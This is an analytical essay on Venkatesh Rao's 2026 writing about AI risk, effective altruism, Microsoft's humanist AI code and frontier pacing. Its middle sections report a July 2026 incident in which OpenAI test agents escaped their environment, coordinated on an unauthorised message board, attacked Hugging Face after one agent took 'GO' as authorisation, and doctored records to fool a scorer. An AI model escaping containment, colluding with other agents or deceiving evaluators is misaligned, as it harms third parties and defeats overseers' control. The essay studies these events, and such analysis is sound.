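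But someone still has to write the rules, enforce them outside the software and repair them when they fail. In 2016, for example, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum smart contracts, and took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The software allowed every step, and the protocol had no way to settle whether the money should be returned. Most of the Ethereum community chose to change the record and return it, while a minority who thought the original rules should stand carried on with the old version as Ethereum Classic.

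In an essay that Bownds reposted in October 2026, Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika suggest more broadly that AGI may arrive as societies of cooperating agents, and they doubt that intelligent agents and markets will be enough to hold such societies together. They argue that concepts such as guilt and innocence can't be reduced to market transactions, so people will have to design institutions for agents that in some ways resemble courtrooms. Rao could fairly reply that a court's roles and procedures are protocols too, but courts also have judges to decide cases the rules don't cover.

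Some of Rao's later writing strengthens the objection. "Descent into the Computational Sublime", from November 2026, starts from that autumn's security crises, including the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to a summary by Google's Gemini that Bownds posted, Rao expects AI to find flaws in old software faster than institutions can patch them, and then AI-assisted mathematics to test the hard problems that cryptography depends on. Digital property and binding commitments rely on those problems, so the rules for identity, disputes and resources would have to keep changing. A single mathematical discovery might allow evil in a system that can't be evil today, and people would again have to decide how to repair it.

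Bownds had asked for the summary because the essay's metaphors and acronyms frustrated him and he did not know the science fiction Rao refers to. In January, in *Venkatesh Rao's 'World Machines'*, Bownds (2026) had already called an earlier essay "a bit opaque and wordy" and said this was usual for Rao. The metaphors also leave Rao's meaning unclear, because a camera, a commodity and a cell nucleus have very different amounts of control over what happens around them. Readers need to know which features of each comparison he means literally, and a chatbot asked to remove the metaphors has to guess.

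## AI risk, the safety movement and the pace of development

Rao was questioning fears about AI well before the newsletter took its present name. In 2022 he published "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism", a title that suggests people exaggerate the human qualities they give machines. The Contraptions archive for 2023 includes "Fear of Oozification". Both titles concern people's reactions more than the machines. By the summer of 2026, though, he thought anthropomorphism was too weak an explanation for how people misread AI, and he cited a large incident as evidence.

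### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, a research group that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, investigated independently, and Rao gives its main figures in "Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses". About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. More than fifty agents found the main board within hours of its creation.

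OpenAI had given the agents hacking challenges to solve. On the board they called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", assigned one another work, and agreed on words for halting or vetoing an action. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing a task but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to do this. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm outside its assigned target, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

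Much of this organisation rested on a mistake. The agents found a shortcut to the answers early on. After reading a paper about the test, they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had reached each answer and reject any that came from the shortcut. They therefore considered any agent that had seen such an answer "poisoned", and large groups worked on making their records look legitimate.

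In "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations", the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told this as a historical epic. By Rao's account, Patel cast one leading agent as Philip of Macedon and another as Alexander the Great, and treated an agent as dying when it ran out of working memory. Zvi Mowshowitz was more interested in theory and called the incident "exactly what has been predicted". He writes from within the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning that did much to start AI safety research. One of the predictions is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals will seek many of the same useful things, such as resources and access. Another draws on functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every system that reasons the way it does. Copies of one model would then have a reason to cooperate. Mowshowitz's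 claim that the theory had passed a test does not depend on Patel being right about the agents' society.

Security critics saw a more ordinary failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer, argues that one can judge an attacker's ability only against the defences it faced. OpenAI had run unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards on poorly isolated systems and failed to monitor heavy computing use. She thinks words such as "rogue" blur the difference between an autonomous machine and a badly specified goal in a badly secured environment. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected instead to Patel's descriptions of the agents as excited and frustrated, which go well beyond the evidence.

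### Walter Mitty and the robot Cutie

Rao thinks that the agents and most of the people interpreting them made related mistakes, which he names after two stories. In James Thurber's "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty" (1939), small events set off a mild man's daydreams. When he drives past a hospital, he imagines he is a famous surgeon in the middle of an emergency. Rao calls it the Mitty effect when someone lets a real but thin cue call up a familiar story, then treats the story's details as evidence. The hospital is real and reasonably brings surgery to mind, but the fame and the emergency come from familiar stories about surgeons.

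In Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941), a robot called QT-1, or Cutie, runs a solar power station. It refuses to believe that humans built it, decides that the station's energy converter is a god called the Master, and converts the other robots. The two engineers on board can't change its mind, but Cutie runs the station perfectly because serving the Master happens to require the right maintenance. The QT effect is acting competently on a false explanation. It makes the Mitty effect harder to correct, since people rarely question an explanation that keeps working.

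The agents' theory about the scorer is Rao's clearest example of the Mitty effect. They started from a real cue in the paper and imagined a world of poisoned agents and scarce clean records. Unlike Mitty, they could act on what they imagined before anything corrected them. Their social vocabulary may be an example of the QT effect. An instruction to "help peers" can spread useful information among agents whether or not they feel anything like solidarity.

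This argument works only if the agents' written reasoning affected what they did. Rao accepts that much of a model's computation never appears in its text, and that some of the text may exist only for human observers. But a model works from what it has already written, as a mathematician works from notes on scratch paper, and on the message board other agents read those notes too. He proposes changing the narration while holding other conditions roughly fixed, to see whether behaviour changes. He takes the "GO" message as powerful evidence that it would. The message is suggestive, but it is a single case without a control, and the agent also learned from it that another agent wanted to proceed.

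Among the human readers, Rao sees the Mitty effect most clearly in Patel. Passing files to later agents does resemble inheritance, but the epic adds loyalty, ambition and mortality that aren't in the data. He thinks Mowshowitz does something similar with functional decision theory. Agents might cooperate because they learned teamwork from human writing, or because they were playing a role, and neither explanation needs the theory. The security critics are prone to the QT effect, and Rao compares their view to explaining an ant trail as a chemical spill. Their advice is good and may well prevent another escape, but its success wouldn't show that nothing new had happened among the agents.

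METR had also used AI to analyse its own evidence, because there was too much for people to read in the time available. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis and produced more than a thousand pages. METR warned that these AI analysts often adopted the perspective of the agent they were studying, which may have favoured anecdotes that made the agents look more impressive or better coordinated. Rao's essay, one of the last he labelled as AI-assisted, adds another layer of AI processing between the evidence and the reader.

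### What the incident showed

Rao thinks both camps conflate three separate claims. He argues that nobody has shown that the agents invented an independent final goal, but that they clearly planned for themselves and appear to have organised themselves to a nontrivial degree.

The conclusion about planning is the best supported, because the agents broke into real systems by routes nobody had laid out for them. The conclusion about organisation rests partly on METR's judgement that comparable agents working alone would probably not have reached some of the group's results. That judgement is reasonable, but if analysts overrated coordination, the error would have distorted it most.

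Rao's first verdict, on goals, is less reassuring than it sounds. Under instrumental convergence, an agent can become dangerous while pursuing the goal it already has, without inventing a new final goal, and the agents did their harm while trying to score well on OpenAI's test. So the verdict weakens the case of people who see a machine uprising, but hardly affects Mowshowitz's.

Rao has a better point against Mowshowitz: any outcome seems to support Mowshowitz's theory. On that theory, agents that guess correctly are reasoning well. When they guess wrongly about the scorer, Mowshowitz replies that they were still reasoning well, because a well-designed test would have included the check they expected.

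Mowshowitz's best answer is that his theory concerns what capable agents will try to do given their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true, so the second case was not a failed prediction. A burglar who covers a dummy security camera still shows that he doesn't want to be filmed. Likewise, the agents tried to deceive a check they thought existed. This answers the charge about the scorer, but not Rao's complaint about functional decision theory, which is that several explanations predict the same cooperation.

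Rao lists quite a few experiments that could tell some of these explanations apart. Researchers could vary whether agents believe that the others are copies of themselves. If cooperation stayed the same, functional decision theory would look like a poor explanation for it. They could also describe the other agents as competitors, or let agents exchange facts without any social vocabulary, to see how much of the organisation depended on words such as "collective". They could change what agents believe about the scorer without changing the scorer itself, or give agents either a lasting shared memory or messages, but not both. In each case they would measure things like how far agents specialise, how false beliefs spread, and how much an agent will give up for the group.

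Rao thinks the cleanest experiment would test the security critics' account. Researchers would fix all of OpenAI's mistakes, then give a large population of agents a safe shared medium and hard, separate tasks. If the agents organised themselves again, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm". A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the agents in July also had a strong shared reason to cooperate, their false belief about the scorer. Rao asks both rationalists and security critics to say in advance which results would count against them. He doesn't do this for his own two effects, and the Mitty effect needs it as much as any theory here, because it is easy to diagnose once a story is known to be false.

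### Effective altruists and humanists

Rao (2026) soon extended his complaint about Mowshowitz to the wider movement in *EA Safety*, published on 17 September. The post was his second most popular of the autumn. He writes as an outsider with long-standing ties to the movement. His blog began at about the same time as Overcoming Bias, the blog where the rationalist community started, and the two shared readers, guest writers and friends. For years he treated the movement as harmless, and he believes its members saw him the same way, but he now thinks it has become too powerful to ignore.

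Rao criticises what he calls the "EA formation", which includes philanthropy, rationalism, research on existential risk, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. It has no membership list, so he counts people as members if its ideas and methods have shaped how they act. He does not think its aims are malign, but he objects that it combines very abstract moral reasoning, with little empirical content, and a strong demand that people act on the conclusions. He thinks its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model, for instance by lowering an estimate from 80 to 60 per cent. They are much worse at doubting the model itself, which might mean admitting that another moral tradition or a practical craft captures something their framework can't represent.

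Three weeks later, Olvera (2026) defended the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, though the piece wasn't addressed to Rao. Olvera argues that people are judging effective altruism by its loudest minority, and that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. Olvera also points to about 340,000 lives saved, mostly those of young children in poor countries, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell, by funding things like bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A.

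That record makes "low-empiricism" a poor description of effective altruism as a whole. It fits predictions about superintelligence better, since nobody can run a trial on those. But the July incident complicates even that narrower criticism. Most of Rao's facts came from an investigation by METR, which grew out of an AI safety organisation. METR also warned about its own AI analysts, which is the kind of doubt about method that he says the formation lacks. His definition weakens his case too, because if the formation includes anyone shaped by these ideas, critics can blame it for any of their failures and defenders can credit it with every bednet they provide.

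Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests a more useful way to doubt the model, which is to separate the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. One can accept the direction and still doubt the timetable. Many people in AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, then surpass the most capable humans, then transform the world very quickly. Williams adds that pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take this whole picture seriously, which is a reason not to dismiss it, though not a reason to believe it.

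Other critics of the movement want humanists to take over. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Rao also worries about effective altruists' power, but two days after "EA Safety" he criticized a humanist project too. In the subtitle of "Humanism without (All) Humans", he accuses Microsoft of putting "corporate muscle" behind "an overweening class of bad AI philosophies", and the title implies that Microsoft's humanism leaves some people out.

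Microsoft had published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that it limits how the company's in-house models behave. Reece (2026), a blogger who liked what he had read of the code, quotes its premise that "people matter more than AI" and thinks this rejects the idea that AI could become humanity's peer. The premise may be part of what Rao dislikes, since it fits badly with his picture of AI as a cell nucleus and people as mitochondria, in which neither can be ranked without the other.

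In Microsoft's defence, nothing in that premise excludes anyone. KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026) quotes the company as saying that humanist AI is meant to support people, "not to replace them". The rules are a better defence. THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" reported that month that models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that reliably obeyed the second rule would not have done what OpenAI's agents did in July. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows whether its models would obey. But as with Cutie, a bad philosophy could still produce good rules. The rules also don't settle who gets to exercise the human control, which is the question Rao's title raises.

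### The case for a slower pace

Between the incident and these two attacks, Rao came out in favour of slowing AI down. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Frontier pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop or release the most capable AI systems. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes Amodei's main reasons, which were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up.

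On 13 September, soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Rao gave a different justification for the idea. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) addresses people who want technology to develop faster. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that a soldier who moves deliberately makes fewer mistakes and so finishes sooner. Amodei asks people to give up some speed for safety, whereas Rao argues that they would lose little or no speed in the long run.

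The saying is true only where fixing mistakes takes longer than avoiding them. AI may well be such a case if a serious accident would lead to hasty and restrictive laws. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI sooner or later, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one. An accelerationist could reasonably prefer a mild limit now to a clumsy one after a disaster. But a company that slows down alone might lose its place to a less careful rival, which would not make AI development any smoother.

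Rao's support for a slowdown mostly follows from what he was already saying about agents, even though he had spent years criticising AI panic. In June he had argued that agents in open domains need constant feedback. The Mitty essay described agents acting on a false story before the world could correct it. Both are reasons to leave more time for correction, and neither depends on superintelligence. Rao had also said in the Mitty essay that the rationalists' theory might produce excellent safety policy even if parts of it were false, so he could adopt one of their policies and attack their philosophy four days later without contradicting himself.

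His willingness to draw a policy from these views was new. In the Mitty essay he had warned that the July incident could not settle broad disputes, such as whether companies should release their models' weights (the numbers that let anyone run a model). By that standard, the incident can strengthen the case for pacing but can't settle it.

Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, shares Rao's dislike of effective altruism but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a philosophy that gives equal moral weight to everyone who might ever exist will always favour safety over innovation and freedom. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that slower progress would also ease the business problems that leading AI companies face because their models improve so quickly. That is a good reason to look closely at what the companies propose, but it isn't evidence that a slower pace would be bad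 for anyone else.

The harder problem is who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI's harms worse, so he doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei compared outside monitoring by METR to banking supervision, but Karpf points out that bank regulators can impose serious penalties. rahulxyz adds that the companies kept releasing stronger models after everyone had supposedly agreed to slow down.

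Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that on 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles that he wants in law, and announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic was also delaying the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks. These measurable steps partly answer rahulxyz, who wrote in September, but the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law, and Anthropic can drop it at any time. By the standard of Rao's "can't-be-evil" futures, it is still only a promise, and a binding version would need someone outside the company to check when each model was first used.
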